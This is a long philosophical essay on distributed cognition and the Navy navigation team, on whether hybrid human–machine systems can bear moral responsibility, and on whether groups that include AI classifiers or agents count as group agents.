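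Clark uses a different test: whether practice has fitted inner and outer processes together so closely that each relies on the other being there. A well-drilled crew might pass. An individual often experiences this fit, as when a skilled plotter thinks about the ship's position and hardly notices the hoey. Blomberg doubts that the same fit matters much in a team, which has no obvious experience of its own. He concludes that the agency claim would support the computation claim, since an agent's computations are plausibly its thinking, but that the agency claim needs a separate argument.

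### Does the ship know where it is?

Hutchins meant his mental language literally. In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen quotes him as saying that applying it to groups with their tools is "not a metaphorical extension at all". His reason is that mathematicians modelled the computer on people who worked through sums with written symbols, and psychologists later modelled the mind on the computer. On this account, the language of computation suited organised groups of people before anyone used it to describe individual minds.

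That is a good reason to say that the team computes, but a weaker one to say that it remembers or knows, because people used "remember" and "know" long before there were computers. According to Clay Spinuzzi's *Symmetry as a methodological move, part III* (2012), Hutchins answers Searle's Chinese Room argument by saying that the room knows Chinese even though the man with the rulebook does not. Searle had already replied to this kind of answer in 1980, arguing that if the man memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

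Vaesen considers a weaker sense of "know", in which something knows a fact if it carries correct information about it. Few people would object to saying that a correctly marked chart knows the ship's position in this sense, but a road sign would also know the distance to the next town.

Ronald Giere accepted that such systems have cognitive processes but denied that they know anything. He had spent time in the 1980s at Indiana University's cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he calls "Who is gathering the data?" a poorly framed question, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gathered it together. He also proposed that something belongs to such a system if it affects the quality of the results. A computer in Montana that processed the laboratory's data would be part of the system, but the coal mines that supplied the power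 station would not, because they only kept the machine running. By the same test, the ship's gyrocompass is part of the navigation system but its generator is not.

In a later paper, *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), Giere argued that the people in these systems are the only sources of agency. When a group produces knowledge, he saw no need to look for a group mind. On his view, we can say that experiments indicate something without naming a subject that knows it. He could therefore credit the crew and instruments together with determining the ship's position, but not with knowing it.

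Vaesen thinks Giere's position collapses into the traditional one, in which only individuals think. The parts of a system normally do less than the whole, just as no single part of a watch keeps time. The Hubble Space Telescope, Giere's main example, collects data, sends it to Earth and makes images, which an astronomer turns into knowledge. If the system's job is to produce knowledge, and only the astronomer can do that, then the astronomer does the whole job and the telescope just supplies evidence. Likewise, the plotter would be the thinker, and the rest of the crew would just supply bearings.

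This argument needs more support, because someone can do the last step of a job without doing all of it. A footballer who taps the ball over the line scores the goal, but the teammates who got it there also helped the team score. Vaesen replies that needing something does not make it part of our thinking, since we also need sunlight to see. If the two descriptions explain equally well, he prefers the traditional one.

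Describing a plotter who receives bearings may be enough to explain an ordinary fix. That description explains much less when the gyrocompass fails, because the important change is in how the recorder and the plotter divide the arithmetic between them. This favours treating the team as the unit of analysis, which Giere can accept without saying that the team knew anything.

### The mark of the cognitive

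Adams and Aizawa accept that a navigation team computes but deny that it thinks. They want a test that separates thinking from other information processing. Philosophers call this the mark of the cognitive. Their main candidate is that thoughts have meaning of their own. The digits 007 in the log stand for a direction only because navigators use them that way, whereas a sailor's thought about the water tower is about the tower without anyone interpreting it.

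Clark has objected that people can also think with symbols whose meaning is set by convention. For example, someone may solve a problem by picturing overlapping circles. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the picture still depends on other thoughts that have their own meaning. But the log also depends on such thoughts, as long as there are navigators to read it, so the question becomes how closely the symbols and the thoughts have to be connected.

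Rupert cites psychology experiments in which people remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they read it. Otto's notebook shows no such effect, and neither does a bearing log, which keeps every legible entry equally well. Rupert concludes that a science of memory would gain little by grouping notebooks with brains. Defenders of the extended mind reply that this standard is too narrow, because an alien might lack our quirks of memory and still remember things.

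Some of this dispute is about how to use a word. According to Blomberg, Giere thought that scientists were free to define "cognition" as a technical term. *Friends with benefits!*, which defends the use of distributed cognition in the study of science, also treats "distributed cognition" as a technical term and argues for a specific criterion. Defining "cognition" so that a team has it doesn't show that the team has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

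### The case for group cognition

Some philosophers have defended group cognition by arguing that organised groups have abilities of their own. Georg Theiner and Colin Allen, with the psychologist Robert Goldstone, asked in 2010 when a group's performance is more than the sum of its members'. They used a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A pile of stones weighs the same if you rearrange it or swap one stone for another of equal weight, so its weight is only the sum of the stones' weights. A navigation team's performance is more than a sum, because the same sailors may do well or badly depending on who does which job and who can hear whom.

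This supports Hutchins's claim that a group's abilities depend on its organisation as well as its members. But bronze also has properties that depend on how its components combine. Anyone who claims the team's ability is mental still needs a reason to count fixing a ship's position as thinking when no single person does all of it.

Bryce Huebner, who calls group-level thinking "macrocognition", also tries to rule out false cases, such as a group whose organisation merely carries out the intentions of a few powerful people. By that rule, an ordinary position fix looks like a poor example, since the Navy designed the procedure and the sailors follow it for the captain. The team's unplanned reorganisation after the gyrocompass failed is a better example. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, reconsider Giere's reluctance to ascribe mental properties to whole systems,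 using two recent attempts to say when this is reasonable.

### Treating people and tools alike

Hutchins traces a bearing in the same way whether it passes into a pencil line or a sailor's thought. In *Concepts of Cognition and Consciousness* (1996), the anthropologist Bonnie Nardi praised his descriptions of tools but objected to treating people and tools alike. A fathometer measures the depth of the water without thinking. Nardi's own approach, activity theory, grew out of Vygotsky's work and starts from what people are trying to achieve. She held that cognition includes awareness and judgment, and she found no evidence in Hutchins's book that the system had awareness or judgment beyond that of its members.

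Nardi also doubted that the navigation organisation had learned anything when the crew found a new way to correct its bearings. If the crew's adjustments had ended in disaster, she would have looked for human errors and badly designed tools rather than say that the organisation had failed to learn. Her argument isn't decisive, because we can say both that a person failed to learn and which processes in the brain went wrong.

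Requiring awareness may also be too strict, since, as Clark and Chalmers noted, much of what happens when people retrieve a memory or use language is unconscious. A requirement for judgment is harder to dismiss. In *Coda and Response to Christine Halverson* (2002), Nardi calls it a "major category error" to put people and artifacts in one class of cognitive agents, because interpretation and imagination cannot be reduced to computation. On the ship, a person had to interpret a suspicious bearing and decide whether to ask for it again.

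*Reading :: Acting with Technology* (Spinuzzi, 2006) explains how Nardi and Victor Kaptelinin later separated several kinds of agency. A tide that pushes a ship sideways has agency only in the sense that it produces effects. A gyrocompass also does a job people gave it. Living things can act on their own needs, but only people act on cultural needs as well as biological ones. Bruno Latour had argued that a speed bump has agency just as a police officer does, because it slows drivers on the authorities' behalf. In Kaptelinin and Nardi's terms, the bump does a delegated job but has no needs.

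Latour welcomed the symmetry that Nardi disliked. He had proposed a ten-year moratorium on cognitive explanations of science because they credited scientists' minds with work that also depended on instruments and assistants. He lifted the moratorium in *Cogito ergo sumus!* (1995), his review of Hutchins's book. Spinuzzi compares Latour to someone who sees a neighbour on the roof and looks for a ladder instead of marvelling at how high the neighbour can jump.

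Latour is awkward to cite in support of the claim that teams have minds. He wrote that Hutchins had "dissolved" the old cognitive explanations, whereas Hutchins wanted cognitive science to explain more. Spinuzzi also complains that Kaptelinin and Nardi judge rival theories by activity theory's goals. He asks whether activity theory implies some symmetry, since in activity theory people and their tools change one another. Symmetry seems harmless as a method, because a researcher can trace a bearing through the hoey and the plotter who uses it without believing that they are the same kind of thing. Nardi's objection is much stronger against the further claim that both think.

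### What observation could settle

Graham Button (1997), in *Book Review*, argues that one could remove all the cognitive theory from Hutchins's book without weakening its description of what the navigators did. The dispute between Hutchins and Giere would remain even if automatic equipment fixed a ship's position and steered by it all night while the crew slept. A follower of Hutchins could say that the ship knew where it was, and a follower of Giere could say that nobody did, even if they agreed about how every part of the equipment worked.

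Observation can test narrower claims, such as whether a team's records and conversations show the same patterns of remembering and forgetting as a person's memory. If they did, Rupert would have less reason to treat the two separately. Even if they did not, anyone who defines memory as storing information for later use could still say that the team remembers.

Blomberg distinguishes between the behaviour of a whole team, such as navigating into port, and the computations inside it. Psychologists make a similar distinction when they explain what a person does by citing beliefs and desires, but also describe processing in the brain that the person knows nothing about. In an ordinary position fix, some member of the team understands each representation used in the computations. The recorder, for example, knows that 007 is a bearing. A sceptic can therefore explain the fix by describing what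 each person read, thought and said. Blomberg suggests that this kind of explanation would probably not be enough if the system computed with representations that no member held as their own, and that it might then be useful to treat the system as a kind of agent.

In an invented case, observers on a hazy day pause slightly before reporting a bearing they are unsure of, and the plotter gives late reports less weight without noticing the pauses. The length of a pause would then represent the reliability of a bearing, although neither the observer nor the plotter thinks of it that way. A researcher could test this by altering the delays on the telephone line and seeing whether the plotted positions changed. The hospital warning system CONCERN may be a real example, since it uses the timing of nurses' checks as a sign of danger, while the nurses are just checking on their patients.

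However, Blomberg's condition seems too easy to meet. A shopper who uses a pocket calculator does not understand the electrical states it works with. The shopper and the calculator therefore compute with representations that no person holds, but hardly anyone would call them a group agent. Such representations may show that people's thoughts do not fully explain what the system does, but they do not show that the system has an aim.

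In *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, Heersmink (2016) ties agency to forming intentions and carrying them out. He argues that Otto and his notebook together are an agent, because Otto uses it so fluently to achieve his own goals, but that a large laboratory usually is not, because no central agent's intentions guide the whole. Giere would disagree about Otto, but both deny that people and equipment become an agent just by producing a result together.

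According to Blomberg, Hutchins and his colleague James Hollan have said that an institution may have goals that its individual members do not. Observers could test this by looking for a team that kept pursuing a goal after its members had stopped wanting it, and then asking whether habit or orders were enough to explain this. The fix cycle is a poor test case, because the people on the bridge presumably also wanted the ship to reach harbour safely.

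## From shared action to shared responsibility

Giere and Heersmink deny that a shared result is enough to make people and equipment an agent. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argues in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008) that it is enough, and that such combinations are also morally responsible for what they do. He develops the argument using everyday cases in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009).

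In one of Hanson's examples, a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue. Hanson says that the student, the database, the hardware and the software did the search together, because the student could not have done it without them, though most people would say that the student did it. On Hanson's view, called extended agency, the doer of an action is the combination of people and things needed to do it.

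Responsibility matters more in Hanson's other main case, Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in several European countries. Its computers rank patients by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between countries. The ranking may determine whether a patient gets an organ, and nobody works it out by hand.

Hanson's argument has five steps:

1. Whatever has to take part in an act belongs to the subject that performs it.
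2. Many acts require machines, tools or animals as well as people.
3. So the subject that performs such an act is a combination of people and things.
4. Moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that performs it.
5. So moral responsibility for such an act lies with the combination.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject step 1 or step 4. Both sound reasonable, but they seem to use "subject" in different senses. Step 4 is plausible if the subject is someone who acts intentionally, such as a driver. In step 1, the subject includes everything that helped produce the result, including the car, and it is far from obvious that a subject in this broader sense can be morally responsible.

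### Is everything necessary part of the doer?

Hanson imagines two conspirators committing a murder. The first lures the victim outside by starting a chase, and the second drives the car that kills the victim. The plan needs both people and the car, so Hanson holds the two people and the car responsible as a whole.

But the plan also needed the victim to give chase. If everything necessary for an act is part of its doer, then the victim is one of the killers. Hanson lets us leave out things that make little difference, such as the make of the car, and things that are always present, such as gravity, but the victim fits neither exception. Someone could reply that the victim only suffered the act. That is a good reason to leave the victim out, but it means that being necessary is not enough, so Hanson needs another reason for including the car.

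Hanson is more convincing when he points out that equipment changes what people can do. A person with a gun is much more dangerous than the same person without one. The philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers offer a simpler explanation, arguing that technology changes which actions are open to people and how attractive each one is. A speed bump makes driving fast less attractive, but the driver still chooses the speed. Illies and Meijers add that whoever changes other people's options has a "second-order" responsibility for doing so.

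Hanson replies to them in a 2014 chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. He asks who has first-order responsibility for a Eurotransplant ranking, which a computer produces without anyone deciding on it. Peterson and Spahn (2010) argue in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* that giving other people a set of options is itself an action, so people are responsible for it in the ordinary way. This suggests an answer to Hanson's question. Someone at Eurotransplant decided how much a year of waiting should count against distance from the donor, and someone decided to use the resulting list. Those people settled many rankings in advance, much as whoever worked out the three-minute rule did part of the plotter's arithmetic.

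Extended agencies also don't last long enough to be held responsible for what they do. In Kroes and Verbeek's volume, Hanson describes a blind man who walks down a street with a stick and later reads a book in Braille. Hanson treats these as two different extended agencies, because each action defines its own. Once a driver who has hit something gets out of the car, the combination of driver and car no longer exists, and only the driver is left to explain what happened.

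### Causing harm and being to blame for it

In the 2008 paper, Hanson treated moral responsibility as "a species of causal responsibility". He based this on consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right or wrong. If results are what matter, it may seem natural to spread responsibility over everything that produced them.

Giere (2008) replied in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that this doesn't follow even for a consequentialist. An object can be causally necessary for a bad result without being morally responsible for it. An example from Peterson and Spahn supports him. A terrorist presses a button on a suitcase to set off an atomic bomb in a city. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, but nobody is hurt if the suitcase is empty. A consequentialist will judge the two acts very differently because of the bomb, but has no reason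 to blame it.

By 2009 Hanson accepted that moral responsibility also requires awareness of the consequences and the freedom to act otherwise, and that only the people in a combination have these. He argued that awareness and freedom are not enough, because the deed also has to happen. In another of his examples, one of two rescuers climbs down a well on a rope to reach a toddler, and the other pulls them both up. Without the rope there would have been no rescue and nothing to praise, so Hanson gives the credit to the rescuers and the rope together.

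Not everything a rescue needs shares the credit for it, even though nobody can deserve credit for a rescue that never happened. A runner needs a track to win a race, for example, but the track shares no credit for the win.

In Kroes and Verbeek, Hanson tries to give the combination the mental qualities it lacks. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he treats having a mind as performing intelligently. Playing the violin is an intelligent performance that needs a violin, so he concludes that the performer, and therefore whatever has the mind, includes the violin. This argument relies on step 1 again, so it gives someone who doubts step 1 no reason to accept it. The 2009 paper denied that the car was responsible by itself, but the chapter goes further and concludes that all the necessary elements share the responsibility, "both causal and moral".

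Hanson also replies to people who say that the driver differs from the car because only the driver has moral responsibility. He argues that in complex systems nobody can separate what the people did from what the computers did. His example is Tierra, a program that simulated evolution, starting with one self-copying digital creature made of 80 instructions. Later generations included parasites, then hosts immune to them, and then parasites that could get past the immunity. The programmer could not predict any of these.

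If a system like Eurotransplant learned in this way, Hanson thinks we could hold only the whole system responsible. But failing to predict a result is not always an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, that spread much faster than expected. When worms were new, people could reasonably disagree about whether this was negligent. A programmer who did the same today would have no excuse, because the danger is now well known. Likewise, people who let a learning system allocate organs would be responsible for the risk they took, even if they could not explain a particular ranking.

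Hanson's most appealing argument concerns a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and eventually becomes president with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility increases each time, although she is the same careful person. Hanson says that only extended agency can explain this, because woman-on-bicycle and woman-with-nuclear-weapons are different subjects. But the duties of a position, which Tognazzini calls role responsibility, also explain the increase, as does the amount of harm she could do. A cook has to be more careful carrying hot oil than cold water, but is the same agent in both cases.

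### Punishing a relationship

People often object that we don't punish machines. Hanson replies that punishment comes after a finding of responsibility and so can't be a test for it. Some criminal trials, for example, have one phase to decide guilt and another to decide the sentence. People also reward and scold dogs without thinking them morally responsible. Hanson further argues that some punishments are aimed at a combination of person and object. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, or a parent takes a toy from a child who is misusing it, the punishment separates the person and object that together caused the trouble.

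The order of events in a trial is weaker evidence than it looks. A court decides guilt first because guilt makes punishment fitting. If being morally responsible means that blame would be fitting, then it matters a great deal that blaming a car is pointless. Heersmink accepts that such punishments dissolve a combination, but points out that only the person minds them. The details of the licence example also count against Hanson. A suspended driver may not drive any car, while anyone else with a licence can still drive the car involved in the offence, so the court has restricted the driver rather than the pair.

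### Surrogates, mediators and supervisors

Other writers give machines a part in moral action without fully accepting Hanson's position. *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) compares computer programs to people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers and stockbrokers. A broker pursues the client's interests, using information from the client and staying within agreed limits. A program that trades shares does much the same for its user.

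If a broker is careless or exceeds those limits, the client can sue. Johnson and Powers suggest that programs also need standards of diligence and authority, perhaps before anyone puts them to work. This is useful advice for designers, but the comparison weakens when something goes wrong, because a broker can pay damages and a program can't. Johnson and Powers ask whether the program, its designers or both should be accountable. Their model also fits Eurotransplant poorly, because its patients compete for the same organs and a lawyer would not normally represent both sides of a dispute.

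The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek starts from how technology influences people's choices. In his main example, which Heersmink discusses, expectant parents see an ultrasound scan. The enlarged image makes the fetus look separate from the mother's body, and the scan may reveal signs of a condition such as Down syndrome. The parents may then face a decision about abortion that they would not otherwise have faced. Verbeek concludes that people and technology share moral agency here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds three kinds of agency in such cases: that of the person acting, the designer, and the artifact that mediates between them.

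Peterson and Spahn accept that technology influences people but deny that this makes it part of an agent. Verbeek had argued that writing tools have a kind of intentionality, because a slow fountain pen encourages careful sentences while a word processor encourages rewriting. Peterson and Spahn answer that a path through an Alpine valley also encourages people to go one way, but has no intentions. Heersmink adds that a prenatal scan only supplies information, and the parents decide. He warns of "moral bloat", in which moral agency is extended to far too many objects because nobody has said how closely an object must be involved.

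Heersmink's own test is how closely a tool is integrated into someone's thinking. Suppose an engineer writes down the arguments for and against releasing a product, reads them over, adds to them and changes their mind. The list is then part of the engineer's moral reasoning, because each step depends on the last. A professional code of ethics is just a source of advice, because someone else wrote it and information passes only from the code to the engineer. The test avoids the problem of the murder victim, but a list can be part of the reasoning without being answerable for the decision.

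Luciano Floridi is interested in good or bad results that come from many acts that hardly matter individually. Heersmink describes Floridi's example of a bank that gives a charity £15 when a customer opens a credit card account, £2.50 if the customer uses it within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. A customer who spends £2,000 generates £22.50, and 100,000 such customers generate £2.25 million, though none of them has done anything especially generous.

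Heersmink objects that the donations simply add up, so the system does nothing beyond what its members do. That is true, but it matters less for harm, since many negligible amounts of exhaust can make a city's air dangerous. Floridi proposes starting with the harm to those affected, then finding which agents helped to cause it and changing their behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he includes artificial agents among these if they are autonomous, interact with their surroundings and can learn. This could be a good way to prevent harm in cases where nobody was at fault, which is how the Navy described the Vincennes. But "responsible" here means something closer to legal liability without fault than to deserving blame.

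The same encyclopedia lists Sven Nyholm both among critics who doubt that computers have the capacities of moral agents and among philosophers who stress technology's active role in what people do. In a 2018 paper, Nyholm combines the two ideas by treating machines such as self-driving cars as limited agents that act under human supervision. The car pursues a goal and follows rules, but people set the goal and can stop the car or change its software, so responsibility stays with them. This is the most natural description of many automated systems, but it does not settle which supervisor is responsible when there are several, such as the car's owner and the company that updates it.

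Heersmink also holds only people responsible. In 2012 Apple's new maps directed some drivers onto a taxiway at Fairbanks airport in Alaska and others into a national park in Australia. He thinks the designers were responsible, as were, to some degree, any users who followed directions that were obviously wrong. He also imagines a sailor on Hutchins's ship who fails to calibrate an alidade, so that the ship hits a rock. The sailor, navigator and captain might share responsibility. If the alidade was faulty, he would excuse all three because the accident was beyond human control. But whoever made or maintained the alidade could perhaps have prevented it.

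Suppose Eurotransplant's computers unfairly passed over a patient. The accounts would describe it as follows:

| Account | What acts | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | People, computers and data together | The whole combination |
| Johnson and Powers | The program, on behalf of its users | Left open between the program and its designers |
| Verbeek | People, through technology that shapes their choices | People and technology together, but not the technology alone |
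| Floridi | Everyone and everything whose acts add up to the result | Those that helped cause it, including a program if it can learn |
| Nyholm | The program, under human supervision | The people supervising it |
| Heersmink | The people, using the program | The people |

### Can people hide behind the combination?

Shared responsibility may give people a way to escape blame. Hanson's chapter in Kroes and Verbeek opens with a defendant in an attempted murder trial who repeatedly testified that "it was the knife that did it". Hanson doubts that this defence would convince many people, but "the system did it" might. Peterson and Spahn worry that bringing artifacts into moral discussions could draw attention away from the people involved.

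However, sharing responsibility need not reduce any individual's responsibility. Each conspirator in Hanson's murder example is fully to blame, and adding another would not lessen anyone's blame. Helen Nissenbaum makes a related distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People seeking damages may stop looking once they find one person to pay, but everyone involved remains accountable. Joint responsibility therefore doesn't excuse anyone, though people may still misuse the idea as an excuse.

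### AI that changes what a person can answer for

A tool can also affect responsibility by changing its user. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss "AI-extenders", devices that use AI to do part of a person's own thinking. They distinguish a person extended by such a device from a person working with a machine as a partner, because the device does not act independently.

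One example is Ilari, an imaginary young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch detects the signs of an attack and reminds him to calm down, and his behaviour improves. It is hard to say whether he now deserves less credit for his self-control, because it takes less effort, or the same credit, because he always meant well. Researchers have already built a similar wristband for children with ADHD.

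Telakivi and colleagues then ask whether a device could affect whether someone is a moral agent at all, at least in some situations. They use three conditions. The person must be able to:

- make free choices
- work out what they ought to do in the light of moral reasons
- be motivated and able to act on that conclusion

Riku, another imaginary user, cares about other people's feelings but can't recognise them. He often upsets people without noticing, so he can't consider what he ought to do about it. A helmet that detects emotion in faces and voices gives him the information he lacks. Once he is used to it, people can hold him responsible in situations where he previously had an excuse.

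Other devices take abilities away. Reko uses an assistant that plans his day and drafts his messages, until his choices come from the device rather than from him. Jari buys a memory aid that sometimes gives him vivid false memories, and he begins to base moral decisions on them. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the devices have undermined the moral agency both men had before using them.

They notice that we tend to treat the good and bad cases differently. Riku's helmet seems to be part of the agent, while Reko's assistant seems to be an outside force acting on him. They defend this by arguing that a device may be part of the process by which someone thinks without being part of the agent, which consists of whatever provides the abilities that moral agency requires.

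This is a better test than Hanson's because it depends on how a device affects the person's ability to choose, not just on whether the act needed the device. But it is awkward to apply to a device that works well on most days. Jari's memory aid would count as part of him when it is right but as outside interference when it is wrong. If it is always part of him, a false memory is his own mistake, whereas if it is always separate, the device has misled him and he may have a complaint against its maker. Telakivi and colleagues cite the view that the hardest questions about responsibility remain the same whichever label we choose.

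Their cases are thought experiments, so they show how a device could affect responsibility, not how often real ones do. In the successful cases the device makes the person responsible for more, whereas on Hanson's view it would take a share of the responsibility. If Riku's helmet stops working in the middle of a conversation, his old excuse applies again, unless the helmet stopped because he forgot to charge it.

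## Do hybrid systems meet the conditions for group agency?

Hanson's combinations of people and things last only as long as a single action, so there is usually nothing left to blame afterwards. An organisation can outlast its members, which makes it a better candidate for responsibility than the combination of a driver and a car. Many organisations are now hybrid systems, in which people and machines contribute to what the organisation decides or does.

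The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the leading account of such groups in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They hold that some organised groups are group agents, with beliefs and goals of their own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
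- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

These conditions are easy to meet. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them, because it registers the temperature, has a target and controls the heating. He therefore offers a further reason for taking talk of a company's beliefs literally. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. List argues that if researchers can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. A crowd of pedestrians fails this test because calling it an agent explains nothing.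 The thermostat arguably fails it too, since an engineer can explain everything it does from its wiring.

List and Pettit add three conditions for responsibility. The agent must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. A company could meet the second condition through its procedures, for example by having an ethics committee that can stop a project. Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" if outsiders can challenge its actions with moral reasons and get reasons back.

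### Two officers and a classifier

A group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose that two officers and a classifier, a program that sorts radar contacts into types, decide by majority vote whether an aircraft is a threat. All three apply the rule that an aircraft is a threat if and only if it is both military and on an attack course.

| | Military? | On an attack course? | Threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
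| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's row is consistent, but the majority's row is not. The group holds, by two votes to one, that the aircraft is military, that it is on an attack course, and that it is not a threat. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

The group could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the answers. It would then conclude that the aircraft is a threat, although two of its three members think otherwise. It could instead vote only on the last question and conclude that there is no threat, but then it could not give a reason, because one majority would deny that the aircraft was civil and another would deny that it was on a harmless course.

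A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In an example that List takes from legal theory, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if they did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But each condition still has two votes in favor, so a court that reasons from the majority vote on each condition will find the defendant liable.

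List and Pettit draw on mathematical results showing that any plausible rule, not just majority voting, can produce such contradictions if it settles each question only from the members' views on that question. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. It may then hold a view that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that a group agent has to develop a mind of its own.

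The example is only an illustration, since warships don't vote on whether to fire. It also shows little about machines in particular, because the numbers would be the same with three officers or three classifiers. A program that combined three classifiers' answers in this way could report a threat when two of them did not, and hardly anyone would say that it had a mind of its own. The dilemma shows that a group's verdict need not match its members' verdicts, but a group agent must also have goals and act on them.

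The choice of voting rule matters morally, however. If most members think an aircraft is both military and on an attack course, most also accept each point separately. A group that votes on the separate points will therefore report a threat whenever a direct vote would, and sometimes when it would not. Whoever chooses that rule makes the group less likely to miss a fighter and more likely to shoot down an airliner. List holds that individuals can be responsible for a group's action if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. The person who chose the rule would count as a designer, even if they were not on the ship.

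### Do group agents exist?

Some philosophers deny that group agents exist. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, wrote in 1975 that ascribing mental states to a group is just an indirect way of ascribing them to its members. When people say that the working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that most workers are. This translation fails for the court, because no judge believes that the defendant is liable. But a sceptic can offer a longer translation, in which three people agreed to follow a procedure, and the procedure produced an answer that none of them would have reached alone.

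Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, defends a view of this kind. She thinks that groups consist of individuals who have aligned their intentions, and that the discursive dilemma shows only that one way of combining their views has failed. The members can relax their requirements or adopt another rule. She accepts that describing a group as an agent is often convenient, but compares this to the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists can derive from the behaviour of particles. She also grants that fining a company can be useful. American regulators fined Facebook about $5 billion for privacy violations, but the cost may fall on an employee who knew nothing about them.

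The comparison with physics doesn't help her much, because a gas has a temperature even though physicists can explain it by the motion of particles. Her point about fines is a good reason to design penalties carefully, but it applies to individuals too, since a prison sentence also harms the prisoner's children. Still, her account is enough for many hybrid systems. If a few people share a plan and use a program to carry it out, a description that mentions only the people, the plan and the program seems complete.

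Researchers can partly test whether treating a group as an agent adds anything. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens could benefit from pollution in their own country but were harmed by the world total, and each country used a voting rule to set its pollution level. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with preferences.

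In a deliberately simple simulation, predictions that treated each country as an agent had errors 89% smaller than those of a no-change forecast when countries used median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the errors were 9% larger than the no-change forecast's. Whether it was useful to treat a country as an agent therefore depended on how it combined its citizens' wishes. The researchers do not claim that predictable, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency.

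Jørgensen and colleagues' other example is a common kind of learning program with two parts. The "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the "actor" chooses actions that the critic will score highly. Neither part aims at the reward, but they prove that, in a simple one-step case, the two together behave like a single agent that does. Hutchins and Hollan had suggested that an institution may have goals its members lack, and this program is a clear, if very small, example of the same pattern. It also meets List's three conditions for agency at least as well as a thermostat does, but it cannot judge whether its goal is a good one.

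### Acting together without forming a group agent

Other philosophers start from what the members intend. On Michael Bratman's theory, two people share an intention to paint a house together if each intends that they paint it together, through the intentions of both and through plans that fit together. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. If one insists on red walls and the other on blue, and neither will compromise, they do not share an intention to paint the house.

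Shared intention differs from group agency. In List's example, people carrying furniture downstairs together act jointly without forming a new agent. A company can be a group agent on his view even if many of its employees only want their wages. Bratman's theory of shared intention requires less organisation than List's account but more of each participant, so it is harder for machines to satisfy. A classifier that labels an aircraft has no intention about what it and the officers will do together and does not adjust its plans to theirs. An AI agent that keeps track of its colleagues' plans and changes its own to fit comes closer, though it is disputed whether such programs have intentions in the required sense.

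Coordination alone does not create a shared intention. Spiegel describes the psychologist Michael Tomasello's example of people who run to the same shelter in a storm, each for their own reasons. Tomasello thinks wild chimpanzees hunting monkeys are similar, because they coordinate their movements but each tries to get the prey for itself. The same caution applies to groups of AI agents. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a collective of AI agents that carried out a joint project, but does not claim that it met all the criteria for corporate agency. It also points out that people looking for someone to blame may pick the most visible coordinator, who may not have been the main source of what the group did.

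In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit requires less of members than Bratman does. Members must intentionally, though not necessarily voluntarily, go along with guidance from an authorised spokesperson or a voice the group has constructed, such as the result of an agreed voting procedure. The group must also be able to make and keep commitments. A radar display cannot intentionally go along with anything, so it could not be a member, but a group that uses one could still meet these conditions.

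### Member, instrument or procedure

The classifier's vote could have come about in several ways. Perhaps a third officer looked at the classifier's output and voted accordingly, which would make the classifier an instrument. Perhaps the ship's regulations counted its output as a vote, which would make it part of the group's procedure, like a rule for breaking ties. Or perhaps it was a member of the group, with a role like the officers'. The tally would be the same in each case, so we can't use the discursive dilemma to decide which description is right.

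Whether the classifier is an instrument or part of the procedure affects who has to answer when something goes wrong. If it is an instrument, the officer who relied on it has to explain why. Köhler argues that this can hold even if current AI systems are agents, because people can be responsible for using an agent as an instrument. If the classifier is part of the procedure, there may be no individual user to ask, and whoever adopted the procedure and could have changed it has to answer instead.

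If the classifier is a member, the group acts through it, much as a company acts through an employee. But people expect an employee to be able to object to an instruction, explain a decision and warn a manager that a plan is dangerous, as well as produce output. A machine that can only produce output is a member merely in the sense that it has a role in the organisation. Some AI agents can now object, explain and warn in some form, so it is more reasonable to call them members. They do not necessarily deserve blame, since a small child can be a member of a family without being to blame for what the family does.

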